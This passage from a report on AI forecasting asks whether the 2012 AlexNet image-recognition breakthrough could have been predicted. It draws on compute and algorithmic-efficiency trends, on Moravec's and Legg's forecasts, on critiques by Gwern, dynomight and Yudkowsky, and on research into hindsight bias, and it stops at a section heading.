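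By 2019, the network EfficientNet-b0 needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet to match AlexNet's result. It learned in about four passes through the images instead of 90, a 22-fold saving, and each pass took half as much arithmetic. The required computation halved every 16 months, whereas GPU price-performance doubled about every 2.5 years. Better methods therefore cut the cost of matching AlexNet almost twice as fast as better hardware did.

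Hernandez and Brown credit several ideas for the gain. Batch normalisation keeps each layer's outputs within a steady range, and residual connections let signals skip layers. Later networks also had fewer connections between units, and their sizes were better suited to the task. A computer search helped choose EfficientNet's design. The figure of 44 depends partly on when Krizhevsky stopped training. Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 passes, and if the original training had ended there, they would have found a 30-fold saving.

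What would this knowledge have been worth in November 2006, when the 8800 GTX came out for $600? At AlexNet's 31% utilisation, one such card does about 1.07 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s. AlexNet itself would have taken

4.6 × 10¹⁷ / (1.07 × 10¹¹) ≈ 4.3 million seconds, or 50 days.

With 44 times less computation it would have taken about 27 hours. The table applies the same arithmetic to the intermediate networks.

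| Network | Saving compared with AlexNet | Time on one 8800 GTX |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1 | 50 days |
| GoogLeNet | 4.3 | 12 days |
| MobileNet | 11 | 4.5 days |
| ShuffleNet, first version | 21 | 2.4 days |
| ShuffleNet, second version | 25 | 2.0 days |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 44 | 1.1 days |

These times are probably too short for the later networks, whose sparse connections make it harder to use a GPU fully. But with a 30-fold saving, the run would have taken only five days even at 10% utilisation. The card's 768 MB of memory would have been a tighter limit.

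With the later methods, researchers would not strictly have needed a GPU, the hardware that usually gets the credit. In the Stanford experiments of 2009, an ordinary dual-core processor took 35 hours to perform 4.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, or about 3.6 × 10⁹ FLOP/s. At that rate, AlexNet would have taken four years to train, but a network with EfficientNet-b0's efficiency would have taken 34 days.

Nobody in 2006 had this knowledge, and much of it exists because AlexNet succeeded. Investment in AI start-ups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, and Hernandez and Brown think this probably helped methods improve so quickly. Their count starts with AlexNet, so it leaves out the progress AlexNet itself represented. Enlarging earlier systems until they matched AlexNet would have taken much more computation, and they suggest that the first appearance of a new ability might represent a 100-fold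 gain or more. A forecaster in 2006 should therefore have given a range of several powers of ten for the required training compute.

### Did cheap trials have to come first?

The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, a draft for the yearly review *2019 News*, that a catch-22 kept researchers from finding the right methods earlier. With those methods, they could have built impressive prototypes on existing supercomputers years before, and the prototypes would have justified the cost. But finding the methods required building many prototypes that failed, and nobody would pay for those on a supercomputer. Progress had to wait until computation was cheap enough for people to fail repeatedly with almost no funding.

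Competition between methods made this worse. When computers are slow and data are scarce, researchers get better results by building in what people already know about the task. General learning methods therefore look worst when they most need support, and few people work on them. Forecasts that they will win once computers are faster sound like wishful thinking. Gwern calls this an "epistemic trap" that ends only when hardware is so cheap that one GPU can produce results nobody can dismiss.

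Gwern is usually willing to trust a graph of a trend, but could not remember one for neural networks and wondered which one a sensible person should have believed. Gwern describes a trap in which few people are running the experiments, so the performance data that would justify a forecast do not exist until shortly before the breakthrough.

A rough calculation supports the claim about quick trials. The Toronto group tested some of its ideas, including max(0, x) and brightness normalisation, on CIFAR-10, and reported in a July 2012 paper that training runs there took about 90 minutes on one GTX 580. The table shows how long such a run would have taken on older hardware, assuming 31% utilisation for the GTX 580 and 8800 GTX and the speed measured at Stanford for the processor.

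| Hardware | Time for one run | Runs in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-core processor (used in 2009) | 9 days | 42 |
| 8800 GTX (2006) | 7 hours | 1,300 |
| GTX 580 (2010) | 1.5 hours | 5,800 |

A researcher could test an idea about every nine days on an ordinary processor and three a day on a $600 graphics card. This difference largely explains why nobody found the methods before GPUs became programmable, but it explains much less of the delay after 2007. By then the cards already allowed more than a thousand small experiments a year, but the field lacked good software, a dataset and people who wanted to do the experiments.

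Google's cluster is further evidence for Gwern's view, because its researchers had an ample budget and still did not discover that learning without labels was unnecessary for this task. The history fits less well with the idea that neural networks had looked useless until then. Understanding AI quotes the journalist Cade Metz's estimate that LeCun's networks at one point read more than 10% of all cheques deposited in the United States. Neural networks had therefore produced undeniable results in the 1990s, but most vision researchers did not consider reading cheques representative of object recognition.

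The blogger dynomight makes a related case with a much larger computer. BlueGene/L, a $290 million machine at a US nuclear weapons laboratory, could do 2.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s by November 2005. Dynomight puts the training compute of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model released in 2019, at about 10²¹ FLOP, which gives

10²¹ / (2.8 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 3.6 million seconds, or 41 days.

The estimates that dynomight collected for GPT-2's training computation range from 1.9 × 10²⁰ to 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, which would have taken the machine 8 to 103 days at full speed. At 31% of full speed, the central estimate would have taken about four and a half months, which is still feasible. The same machine could in theory have done AlexNet's computation in under half an hour, although nobody could have split such a small network efficiently across so many processors.

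One explanation for why nobody built a large language model in 2005 is that the right kind of network did not exist and the laboratory cared about weapons. Dynomight thinks this still leaves unexplained why nobody was inventing such networks or building supercomputers for them. The more basic problem was that nobody knew what a large language model would cost or how good it would be. In 1961, the planners of the Moon landing understood the physics and knew what success would look like, so they could justify a huge investment in advance. Language model researchers had to take small steps. Cheaper computation allowed more experiments, and promising results then attracted the people and money for larger ones.

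Dynomight uses a thought experiment to separate knowing the goal from knowing the method. Civilisation collapses and later recovers the technology of 2005, but all people remember about language models is that 10²¹ FLOP and a huge amount of text are enough to build a useful one. Dynomight guesses that they would build it sooner than we did, even though they would have to reinvent every technique. One reader objected that there may not have been enough text. GPT-2 learned from 40 GB of web pages that Reddit users had recommended, and it is unclear whether anyone could have collected that much suitable text in 2005.

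### Could AlexNet have come ten years earlier?

Andrej Karpathy, a deep-learning researcher, asks in *Nature of progress in Deep Learning* what could have made AlexNet happen ten years earlier, in 2002, when CUDA, Mechanical Turk and ImageNet did not yet exist. He finds it hard to name any single measure other than supporting large organisations that gradually improve the software and hardware other people build on.

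Computation may already have been cheap enough in 2002 for someone who had the later methods. If ordinary processors doubled in speed every two years, one from 2002 was about 11 times slower than the Stanford processor of 2009. The 34-day run would then have taken a little over a year on one computer. If the work could be shared efficiently, it would have taken a month on 13 computers, which a university could have afforded.

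The labels are also less of an obstacle than Li and Deng's estimate of 18 years suggests, because that estimate was for all of ImageNet and the contest used less than a tenth of it. At the same rate, their undergraduates could have labelled the contest's 1.3 million images in 1.7 years. Finding suitable photographs would have been harder, because there were fewer pictures on the web. Understanding AI argues that collecting the images would have been hugely expensive before Google and Mechanical Turk. Still, an organisation that knew the result in advance would have had good reason to pay for it.

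A determined group with knowledge from the future could perhaps have produced the breakthrough in 2002, at least with fewer categories. Without that knowledge, nobody had a good reason to spend two years labelling photographs for a method that performed worse than its rivals. Gwern thinks that sending back only the ideas would not have been enough, and points out that researchers introduced residual connections in the 1980s to no effect, and others reinvented them in 2015. In *Scaling hypothesis revisited*, Gwern describes the same pattern in more recent papers that had the right idea but too little data and computation to make it work.

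Dynomight is more hopeful about what a little knowledge could do, but the people in the thought experiment have a trusted statement that the goal can be reached with a certain amount of resources, so they can keep going through many failures. People who have only an idea, with no result attached, lack that assurance. The field's response to AlexNet fits this view, since most contestants switched to convolutional networks within a year of seeing that they worked.

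The history also gives some support to Karpathy's answer. CUDA and ImageNet were general tools that a company and a university built at considerable cost, and neither was designed for AlexNet, the network that made them famous. But someone who followed Karpathy's advice in 2002 would not have known which tools to build. Gwern doubts that even well-run research funders can make a technology work before its time, and thinks they do better by filling gaps once the technology is maturing. In 2009 or 2010, such a funder might have noticed that ImageNet and CUDA were both available and paid someone to combine them. That could have brought AlexNet forward by a year or two, but hardly by ten.

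### Which condition came last?

| Condition | Date | How predictable was it? |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks trained by backpropagation | By 1990 | Already known |
| CUDA | 2007 | Partly, from the growing programmability of GPUs |
| ImageNet | 2009 | Hardly at all before 2007, but public from 2009 |
| Speed for a one-week run at $1,000 | Early 2010 | Yes, given the right training compute |
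| max(0, x) | 2010 | Only as part of a general rate of improvement |
| Decision to train a network on ImageNet | 2011 | Only as a chance per year |
| Dropout | July 2012 | Only as part of a general rate of improvement |

Dropout came last, but it was not clearly indispensable. The July network without dropout had a top-1 error of 48.6%, compared with 45.7% for the best hand-designed system. Averaging five AlexNets later reduced their top-5 error by about a tenth. If averaging had removed 5% to 10% of the July network's top-1 errors, its error rate would have been between 44% and 46%, roughly level with the hand-designed system. Without dropout, the 2012 contest might have been close, and the clear victory might have come a year or two later through another remedy for overfitting.

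Someone also had to decide to try. The images, the chips, CUDA and the max(0, x) activation function were all available from the middle of 2010, so anyone who wanted to build a large network could have begun then. The last indispensable condition was met in 2011, when Sutskever persuaded Krizhevsky to try. A forecaster could have worked out from prices and public datasets that the opportunity existed, but its use depended on a handful of people, who then needed a year to make the network work, so the result came in 2012.

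## Who had forecast AI progress from computing power, and how well did they do?

A few people had been using the falling cost of computation to forecast AI for decades before AlexNet. Two of them made forecasts detailed enough to check: the roboticist Hans Moravec, who started in the 1970s, and Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010. Both mainly predicted machines as capable as people, so we have to work out what their forecasts implied about recognising photographs.

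### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, argued that AI programs improve at the same pace as the computers available to researchers. To estimate how many millions of instructions per second (MIPS) a computer would need to match a person, he started from the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Researchers understood its function fairly well and had written robot vision programs that did something similar.

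1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each reports an edge or a movement in its own patch of the image. The retina processes about ten images a second, which makes 10 million detections.
2. A vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching all of it takes about 100 million MIPS.

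Moravec expected $1,000 computers to reach that speed in the 2020s.

The last step is the weakest. In a 1998 comment on the paper, Anders Sandberg pointed out that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which would reduce the answer to between 1 million and 10 million MIPS. His own rough count of signals between groups of neurons gave 10 billion MIPS. The lowest and highest of these figures differ by a factor of 10,000, or about 13 doublings of computer speed.

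Moravec also changed his own figure, as he recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). In 1974 he estimated the brain's computing power at a trillion operations a second and thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could build a computer that fast in about ten years. By the mid-1980s he had raised the estimate to 10 trillion, which he expected from a $10,000 computer by 2020 or 2030. In 1998 his estimate was 100 trillion, from a $1,000 computer. This required 100 times more speed per dollar than the previous forecast, but the date hardly moved because computing costs had fallen faster in the 1990s.

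### The ladder of vision tasks

The paper's list of what vision programs could do at each computer speed is more useful for predicting AlexNet. The dates below for the two fastest speeds are this report's projections, which start from the 500 MIPS that Moravec says AI programs had in 1998 and assume that speed doubles every one to two years.

| Speed | Vision task | When AI researchers had it |
|---|---|---|
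| 1 MIPS | Tracking a white line or spot | 1960s to 1990 |
| 10 MIPS | Following complex grey patches | Early 1990s |
| 100 MIPS | Following roads | Mid-1990s |
| 1,000 MIPS | Coarse three-dimensional awareness | 1999–2000 (projected) |
| 10,000 MIPS | Finding three-dimensional objects in clutter | 2002–2007 (projected) |

The task in the last row is the closest to ImageNet. Moravec based the computing speed for this task on programs that picked objects out of a bin or a stereo image in about an hour at 10 MIPS. An hour at 10 MIPS is 36 billion instructions, which a 10,000 MIPS computer would finish in 3.6 seconds.

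AlexNet needs 1.43 billion FLOP to classify a photograph. If one FLOP counts as one instruction, a 10,000 MIPS computer could classify

10 billion / 1.43 billion ≈ 7 photographs a second.

The true rate would be lower, because an ordinary processor also uses instructions to fetch the numbers. The winning entry needed more computation, about 100 billion FLOP or ten seconds at this speed, because it ran seven networks, each on ten crops of the photograph. Moravec's 36 billion instructions fall between the figures for one network and for the full entry, a surprisingly good match. But the tasks were only loosely alike. A program that picks parts from a bin usually looks for shapes its programmers specified, while AlexNet had to name any of a thousand kinds of object.

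Training a network takes far more computation than running it. A 10,000 MIPS computer would have needed about 530 days to perform the 4.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP used to train AlexNet. Moravec anticipated this difference and expected "big computers at the factory", perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one inside a robot, to process the training data and pass the results on to many robots. A factory computer of 10 million MIPS would have trained AlexNet in 13 hours. Krizhevsky's two graphics cards ran at the equivalent of about 970,000 MIPS, roughly 100 times the speed in the table's last row.

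A forecaster who confused the two requirements would have been wrong by 6.6 doublings. The next table shows when researchers would have reached each speed, again starting from 500 MIPS in 1998.

| Doubling time | Speed to run AlexNet (10,000 MIPS) | Speed to train it in under a week (970,000 MIPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year (Moravec's rate for the late 1990s) | 2002 | 2009 |
| 18 months (his rate for the 1980s) | 2004 | 2014 |
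| 2 years (his rate for earlier decades) | 2007 | 2020 |

With a one-year doubling time, the training date is within two years of the launch of the GTX 580. Some of this accuracy is luck. By 2009 the trend required about a million MIPS, but in the Stanford experiments the dual-core processor reached only 3,600 million FLOP/s on a neural network, and the GTX 280 reached 260,000 million. Ordinary processors had fallen far behind the trend for this kind of work, and only graphics chips were anywhere near it. Moravec did not expect this. In a 1998 reply to a commenter who had raised the benefits of specialised hardware, he called graphics hardware a good example but added that its advantage "may be fleeting", because general-purpose chips tended to catch up.

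### What Moravec expected computing power to do

Moravec did better at predicting what kind of program faster computers would favour. He wrote that at 1 MIPS the best results came from carefully hand-crafted programs, but that by 100 MIPS programs had so many adjustable parts that learning set them better than a programmer could. His example was programs that read printed text. In the late 1980s these relied on hand-made detectors for parts of letters. Trainable ones followed once computers passed 100 MIPS, and the best ones in 1998 learned everything from data. He expected learning of all sorts to become more important as computers grew faster.

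This closely describes what happened at ImageNet 14 years later, but Moravec did not expect neural networks to win. In a reply to Sandberg, he wrote that learning methods more specialised for their situation seemed "much superior for robots". Someone who took his advice in full would have backed learned vision, but probably not a network like AlexNet.

He also explained why price trends alone had been a poor guide. General computer power grew 100,000-fold from 1960 to 1990, yet the typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, attributes this to shrinking budgets, as AI researchers went from $10 million machines in the mid-1960s to $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 machines in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations later that decade. In the affordability formula from the first section, the budget B fell as fast as the price-performance P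 rose, so their product stayed the same and the date of affordability never got closer. A forecaster in 1965 with a perfect price curve who assumed a constant budget would have expected 25 years of progress that did not happen.

By the 1990s researchers were using machines that cost a few thousand dollars, and the price had little room to fall further. From then on, the computing power available to each program doubled about every year. This gave Moravec a good reason to expect faster progress after 1990 than before, and that reason does not depend on comparing computers with brains.

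### Does the typical or the largest computer set the pace?

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whether Moravec meant that progress depends on the median researcher's computer or on the most powerful computer that any AI researcher can use. If the median matters, a funder could speed up AI by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing everyone else. If the most powerful computer matters, Moravec needed to show that no AI researcher had used a computer faster than 1 MIPS between 1960 and 1990.

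Moravec replied that AI researchers had hardly any access to supercomputers, since nearly all of them were used to design nuclear weapons or break codes. The large machines that AI laboratories received were often disappointing. He had tried half a dozen ways of running his robot program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors and never got more than about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 on his desktop workstation. He admitted that taking the equipment from 99% of laboratories and giving it to the other 1% would make each remaining researcher's computer 100 times faster, putting them about seven years ahead. But he thought the political reaction would cut funding by 90%.

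Hanson pointed out that even then the remaining researchers would have more computing than before, so the proposal should still appeal to him. Moravec then wrote a simple model in which 1,000 researchers with ordinary computers reach human-level AI in year 20. If the same money were spent on fewer people and faster machines, 500 researchers could do it in year 19, 125 in year 17 and ten in year 14, provided that so few people could make all the necessary discoveries. Moravec doubted that ten could, writing that many contributions depend on luck, "and luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". Hanson replied that the model still needed a formula relating the rate of successful trials to the number of researchers and the speed of their machines.

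AlexNet helps test this disagreement. Moravec put the largest supercomputers of 1998 at "a few million MIPS". At 3 million MIPS, one could in theory have done AlexNet's training computation in under two days. The largest computers were therefore fast enough 14 years before AlexNet, whereas $1,000 worth of graphics cards became fast enough less than three years before it. This is evidence for basing forecasts on the typical computer, or at least one that a student can keep running for a year. The comparison is imperfect because the photographs needed for training were also missing in 1998. But Google had both the photographs and a very large cluster by 2011, and the better method still came from two graphics cards in a bedroom.

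Hanson's other objection was that Moravec had chosen favourable examples, namely chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting. Many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they seemed to be limited by processor speed. The researchers preferred fields where they thought the limit was how much a program knew, so faster computers might not help. This objection is serious for a forecast of human-level AI, but much weaker for a forecast of AlexNet, because Hanson himself listed image analysis among the fields that seemed limited by speed.

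Hanson also asked whether progress in gathering knowledge would follow hardware. He seems to have been right to ask, since no improvement in processors could have supplied ImageNet's labels. Moravec eventually conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if researchers suddenly received enormous computers, but he maintained that computing power determined the pace of progress at the time.

### Legg's forecast of 2009

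At the end of 2009, while working with neuroscientists in London, Legg published a yearly review of his predictions, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009). He gave a probability distribution for when roughly human-level AI would arrive. The most likely year was 2025 and the mean was 2028, with a 90% chance that the date would fall between 2018 and 2036.

He supported this with a graph of the fastest supercomputers of the previous 50 years, from which he predicted a machine of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s by 2020. This was a good forecast, since the fastest supercomputer of 2020 reached a little under half that speed on the standard test and another passed 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 2022. Wood (2009) reports in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* that Legg had also assumed, in a talk a few weeks earlier, that desktop computers with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be widely available by the early 2020s.

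The desktop forecast was more optimistic. Legg wrote that a PC with two high-end graphics cards already managed about 10¹³ FLOP/s, so reaching 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in about 12 years required the speed to double every 1.8 years. If the speed of such a PC followed Epoch AI's price-performance trend of 2.5 years per doubling, it would reach that level only in 2026.

Krizhevsky trained AlexNet on the kind of machine Legg had described, a PC with two graphics cards. Legg's figure was about three times the combined peak of two GTX 580s, so he was either rounding up or thinking of faster cards from AMD. He had also read that less powerful cards sped up the learning of deep belief networks about 100 times, which probably refers to the Stanford experiments. Unlike Moravec, he gave a reason to expect graphics chips to keep their advantage. A chip's energy use rises with the square of its frequency, so a chip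 with a tenth of the frequency and 100 times as many cores can do ten times as much parallel work for the same energy.

At 31% utilisation, Legg's PC would have trained AlexNet in about 41 hours. He did not make this calculation, but he concluded that computing power was probably no longer holding AI back and that the main question was finding the right algorithms. He guessed that within ten years deep belief networks or one of several related methods would be good enough to play the role of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, in an AI system. His candidates thus included deep networks, but the methods he had in mind build a model of their input, mostly without labels, whereas AlexNet learned only from labelled photographs.

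These forecasts of human-level AI implied almost nothing about vision by 2012, because good vision could arrive long before the other abilities a human-level machine would need. If Legg's 90% range left equal chances on either side, he gave only a 5% chance of human-level AI before 2018. That forecast was equally consistent with a breakthrough in image recognition in 2012 and with none until 2017.

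Two years later, on 31 December 2011, Legg left his dates unchanged but added a more specific forecast of an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years. It would have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, all essentially learned instead of programmed, and would solve a range of simple problems, including new ones. Legg thus forecast learned vision nine months before AlexNet, but his deadline was the end of 2019, so even a reader who trusted the forecast completely would have had no reason to pick 2012.

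By 2019 there were separate learned programs for each ability, but combining them in one system took longer. In 2022 DeepMind introduced Gato, a single network that could describe images, hold simple conversations, play games and control a robot arm, though it did not process sound.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the future of AI, criticized the confidence of Legg's 2009 forecast at the time. He said that with a 90% range of only 18 years, Legg needed to explain why other well-informed people, such as the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum, disagreed. Legg replied that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and computing trends had roughly similar estimates, but admitted that they were probably a biased sample. In an interview from around the time of the proto-AGI forecast, Legg put the 90% point of his forecast at 2050, which is a much longer tail.

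The main forecast is still unresolved. 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times interview, reports that in September 2026 Legg still gave a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028. In 2009 he had predicted that sceptics would deny human-level AI when it came. Legg was among those who disagreed in 2026 when OpenAI's president and Nvidia's chief executive declared that it had arrived.

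### Can a hardware graph give a date?

The writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that forecasts of this kind cannot work. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, presents the objection as a dialogue with an imaginary Moravec of 1988. The date on which AI reaches some level depends on three things:

- how much computing power is available over time
- how fast knowledge of algorithms and cognition improves
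- how much computing power the task needs at each level of knowledge

Only the first can be read off a graph. Little is known about the other two, and the forecast date is unreliable if either is unknown.

In the dialogue, Moravec predicts human-level AI for about 2010. Several readers thought this was unfair to Moravec. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, traced the date to a passage saying that enough computing power for a humanlike machine would cost $10 million before 2010 and $1,000 by 2030. He read Moravec as expecting major effects between those dates. Moravec's own recollection, which puts the affordable machine in 2020 or 2030, supports this reading. Yudkowsky's more general point does not depend on which reading is right.

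Shulman replied in the comments under Yudkowsky's essay. He argued that progress depends on computing power, human research effort and time. Computing power has grown by many factors of ten and research effort by only a few, so he thought forecasts should give computing power the most attention, though not all of it. He also thought one could estimate how much of the progress came from hardware. For example, researchers have run old and new chess programs on old and new computers. They can also study natural experiments, in which something outside AI abruptly changes the supply of computation, such as the arrival of general-purpose computing on GPUs. Shulman read such evidence as showing that hardware tended to contribute more to progress than software. He conceded that AI was years behind Moravec's forecasts.

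Vanessa Kosoy, another AI safety researcher, replied that this seemed to fail some obvious tests, such as whether older kinds of classifier could match modern image recognition with any reasonable amount of extra computation. Mark Xu suggested that every method has a range in which more computation helps, and that new methods matter largely because they extend that range. Christiano's comparison of chess programs shows how much the result depends on the starting point. Modern software would have cut the computation needed to win the 1995 computer championship about 50-fold, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of that computation by far more than 1,000-fold. But software looks much more important if the aim is to play at the level of 2015, because the old programs cannot reach that level on any realistic computer.

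ImageNet fits Xu's description well. Every team could buy the same graphics cards, but the University of Amsterdam's GPU-trained classifier of 2011, which used hand-designed features, had about twice AlexNet's error. GPU computing therefore made a large difference, but only to teams with a method that could use it. The result of one contest isn't enough to divide the credit between hardware and method, because neither alone would have produced that result.

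Shulman's approach is also hard to use for dating AlexNet. GPUs became easy to program in 2007, but this natural experiment didn't show its main effect on photographs until the breakthrough in 2012. Most of the studies he cites also appeared after 2012, so a forecaster in 2010 who agreed with him entirely could still have lacked the numbers to make the prediction.

Yudkowsky's objection is strongest against forecasts made long in advance. In 1998 nobody had trained anything like AlexNet, so an estimate of the computation it needed could easily have been wrong by a factor of 100. An error that large moves the forecast date by seven years if computing power doubles every year, and by 13 if it doubles every two. By February 2012 the record-breaking networks for small images had given a rough idea of the computation needed, which reduced the uncertainty Yudkowsky considers fatal but did not eliminate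 it.

### Was deep learning easy to predict?

Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) concludes that the past decade's progress was "easily predicted" by anyone who listened to the right people, who held that simple networks become more capable with enough data and computation. By Gwern's estimate, everyone who genuinely believed in deep learning in 2010 would have fitted into a moderate-sized conference room. Gwern names Moravec, Legg, Schmidhuber, Sutskever and Dario Amodei, and admits to dismissing such views in 2004 as close to numerology.

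Part of this verdict holds up well. Moravec wrote in 1998 that powerful enough supercomputers would soon exist but that nobody would use them for AI, which would have to wait until such power was affordable. Others drew the opposite conclusion from the same hardware figures. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Jim Gray, who joked in 1999 that intelligence should appear in supercomputers "any day now" and took its absence as a sign that something fundamental was missing. Moravec's explanation, that hardly anyone was trying, was better.

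An anecdote in the same essay shows how easily slow computers could mislead capable people. Peter Norvig, who later co-wrote the standard AI textbook, heard Hinton speak at Berkeley in about 1981. He and other students then built a neural network and tried it on a real problem. It had not finished learning after about two days, so they gave up and returned to other methods. Gwern estimates that the attempt used at most about 8.6 billion FLOP, which is the amount AlexNet uses to classify six photographs.

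The match between Moravec's numbers and AlexNet is weaker evidence than it looks. Gwern compares Moravec's $1,000 computer with Krizhevsky's two $500 GPUs. But Moravec chose $1,000 as the price at which a machine with human abilities would be cheaper than a person, and he had not predicted that object recognition would become possible at that price. He expected the machine to have 100 million MIPS, and the two GPUs' theoretical peak was about 3% of that.

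The people on Gwern's list also held different theories. Moravec thought other learning methods were superior to neural networks, and Legg expected AI to need the right algorithms for several parts of the brain. Sutskever was much closer to the view Gwern describes, and he acted on it. But they all believed that computing power mattered more than most of their colleagues thought.

Expecting AI to follow from faster hardware was not enough to choose the right method. In 1998, the computational scientist Włodzisław Duch reminded Moravec of the Fifth Generation project, a Japanese effort to build fast computers for logical reasoning. Its leaders shared that expectation but used the hardware for a different method. They advertised how many logical inferences per second their machines would perform, and little came of the project. Today we can leave them out when we list the people who forecast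 correctly, but an outsider in 1990 could not have known to do so.

So deep learning was fairly easy to predict for someone who already held the right theory, but hard for someone who had to choose among theories. Gwern seems to recognise this elsewhere, asking whether those who ignored neural networks were wrong "or just unlucky". Ignoring them was probably reasonable for most of the period, but it was much harder to defend by early 2012, after their run of wins on smaller tasks.

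### The decade, the mechanism or the event?

| Forecast | What it implied about vision | How it turned out |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec (1998), vision tasks by speed | Finding objects in clutter at 10,000 MIPS, which researchers would have by 2002–2007 | About the right speed for running AlexNet, but 100 times too slow for training it |
| Moravec (1998), role of learning | Learned programs would replace hand-made ones as computers got faster | Right, but without a date |
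| Moravec (1998), robots | Perception and movement like a lizard's by 2010 | Probably too early, and hard to score |
| Legg (2009) | Deep networks or a related method might do the cortex's job within ten years | Roughly the right family of methods, but the wrong kind of training |
| Legg (2011) | Basic learned vision by the end of 2019 | Right, with seven years to spare |

These forecasters were most accurate about how progress would happen. Moravec in particular predicted that cheap computers would let learning replace hand-design, 14 years before this happened at ImageNet. He did not foresee the roles of neural networks, graphics chips or a large collection of labelled photographs, though Legg had identified the first two by 2009.

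Legg and Moravec deserve partial credit for getting the decade right. Legg correctly forecast learned vision by 2019, but by then deep networks had already beaten other methods on several benchmarks. Moravec's trend gives a date between 2009 and 2020 only if you plug in the compute used to train AlexNet, which he could not have known.

Neither Moravec nor Legg predicted the ImageNet breakthrough or named a contest, an error rate or a year for object recognition. Moravec could hardly have done so 11 years before ImageNet existed. Even Legg's proto-AGI forecast, if we spread its probability evenly over its eight years, gives only about a one in eight chance that basic learned vision would arrive in 2012.

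## What could a forecaster have said at each date before the result?

A careful outsider could have estimated the probability that a neural network would win without being able to name the exact year. Using only what was public at each of four dates, we estimate that this probability rose from under 1% at the end of 2006 to about 85% in August 2012, with more than half of the increase in the last eight months.

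### Rules for a fair hindcast

1. The information cutoffs are fixed: the ends of 2006, 2009 and 2011, and 31 August 2012.
2. The target must be fixed in advance. Here it is that within three years of the cutoff, a neural network trained on GPUs wins an open contest in recognising objects in ordinary photographs, with at least 100,000 training images and 100 categories.
3. The method must be stated. The forecaster estimates the chance that somebody holds such a contest, the chance that a capable group enters a GPU-trained network if so, and the chance that this network wins if entered, then multiplies the three.
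4. The forecast has to beat a simple rival. The rival assumes that hand-designed features will keep winning and allows a 10% chance of a change in any three-year period.
5. False alarms count as well as hits. A rule that predicts AlexNet but also predicts breakthroughs that never came is a poor rule.

PASCAL VOC is too small to qualify, and the 2011 traffic-sign contest doesn't count because its organisers supplied the location of every sign. The definition still relies on some hindsight, since nobody in 2006 had much reason to single out contests of this size.

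The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The window that starts at the end of 2006 contains no win, while the other three all include AlexNet's.

### How much does knowing the answer distort the forecast?

People who know how something turned out tend to think it was likely all along. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, tested this on students in Israel. They read a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal, and estimated the probabilities of four possible outcomes. One group read only the account, while four other groups each read an added sentence that named a different outcome as the true one, so three of the four received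 a false ending. Students who were given no ending put the chance of a British victory at 34% on average, compared with 57% among those who read that the British had won.

Telling people that an outcome had happened raised the probability they gave it in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have if they had not known the ending, and the rise was still 9.2 points. A third group guessed what other students, who did not know the ending, had answered, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high. People therefore misjudge what others could have known almost as badly as they misjudge what they could have known themselves.

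The ending also changed which facts seemed important to the students. Those who read that the British had won gave more weight to the remark that British officers had learned caution only after serious setbacks. Similarly, someone who knows about AlexNet will probably notice the Stanford team's fast GPU training in 2009 and may overlook the shallow method that retook the CIFAR-10 record in 2011.

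The size of hindsight bias is uncertain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an online record of attempts to repeat Fischhoff's study, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures. In Fischhoff's data, telling people that an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds they gave it. A simple correction is therefore to halve the odds we now give to anything that happened and double the odds we give to anything that did not. If the failed replications are right, this correction is too strong.

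### Cheap GPUs without a breakthrough

Studying this case only because a jump occurred leads to a different error. If cheap GPU computation were enough to produce a breakthrough, others who used it should also have had one in the same years.

Some early users of GPUs saw little improvement. The University of Amsterdam team, which used a GPU for its hand-designed features in 2011, barely lowered its ImageNet error the next year. In biology, Folding@home, a project that simulates protein folding on volunteers' computers, released a program for graphics chips in October 2006. But in CASP, a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins, results on the hardest targets hardly improved between 2006 and 2012. The large jumps came in 2018 and 2020, when DeepMind entered the contest with neural networks. Most weather services kept their models on ordinary processors until well after 2012, so weather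 simulation, a use Nvidia's chief executive had hoped for, is not a fair test.

A forecaster who expected a jump wherever researchers adopted GPUs would have been right about speech and photographs but wrong about protein shapes and hand-designed vision systems. Four hand-picked cases can't reliably show how often adopting GPUs leads to a jump. Still, both jumps involved neural networks, so the forecaster should have asked where GPU-trained networks would work.

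### How well do technology curves forecast?

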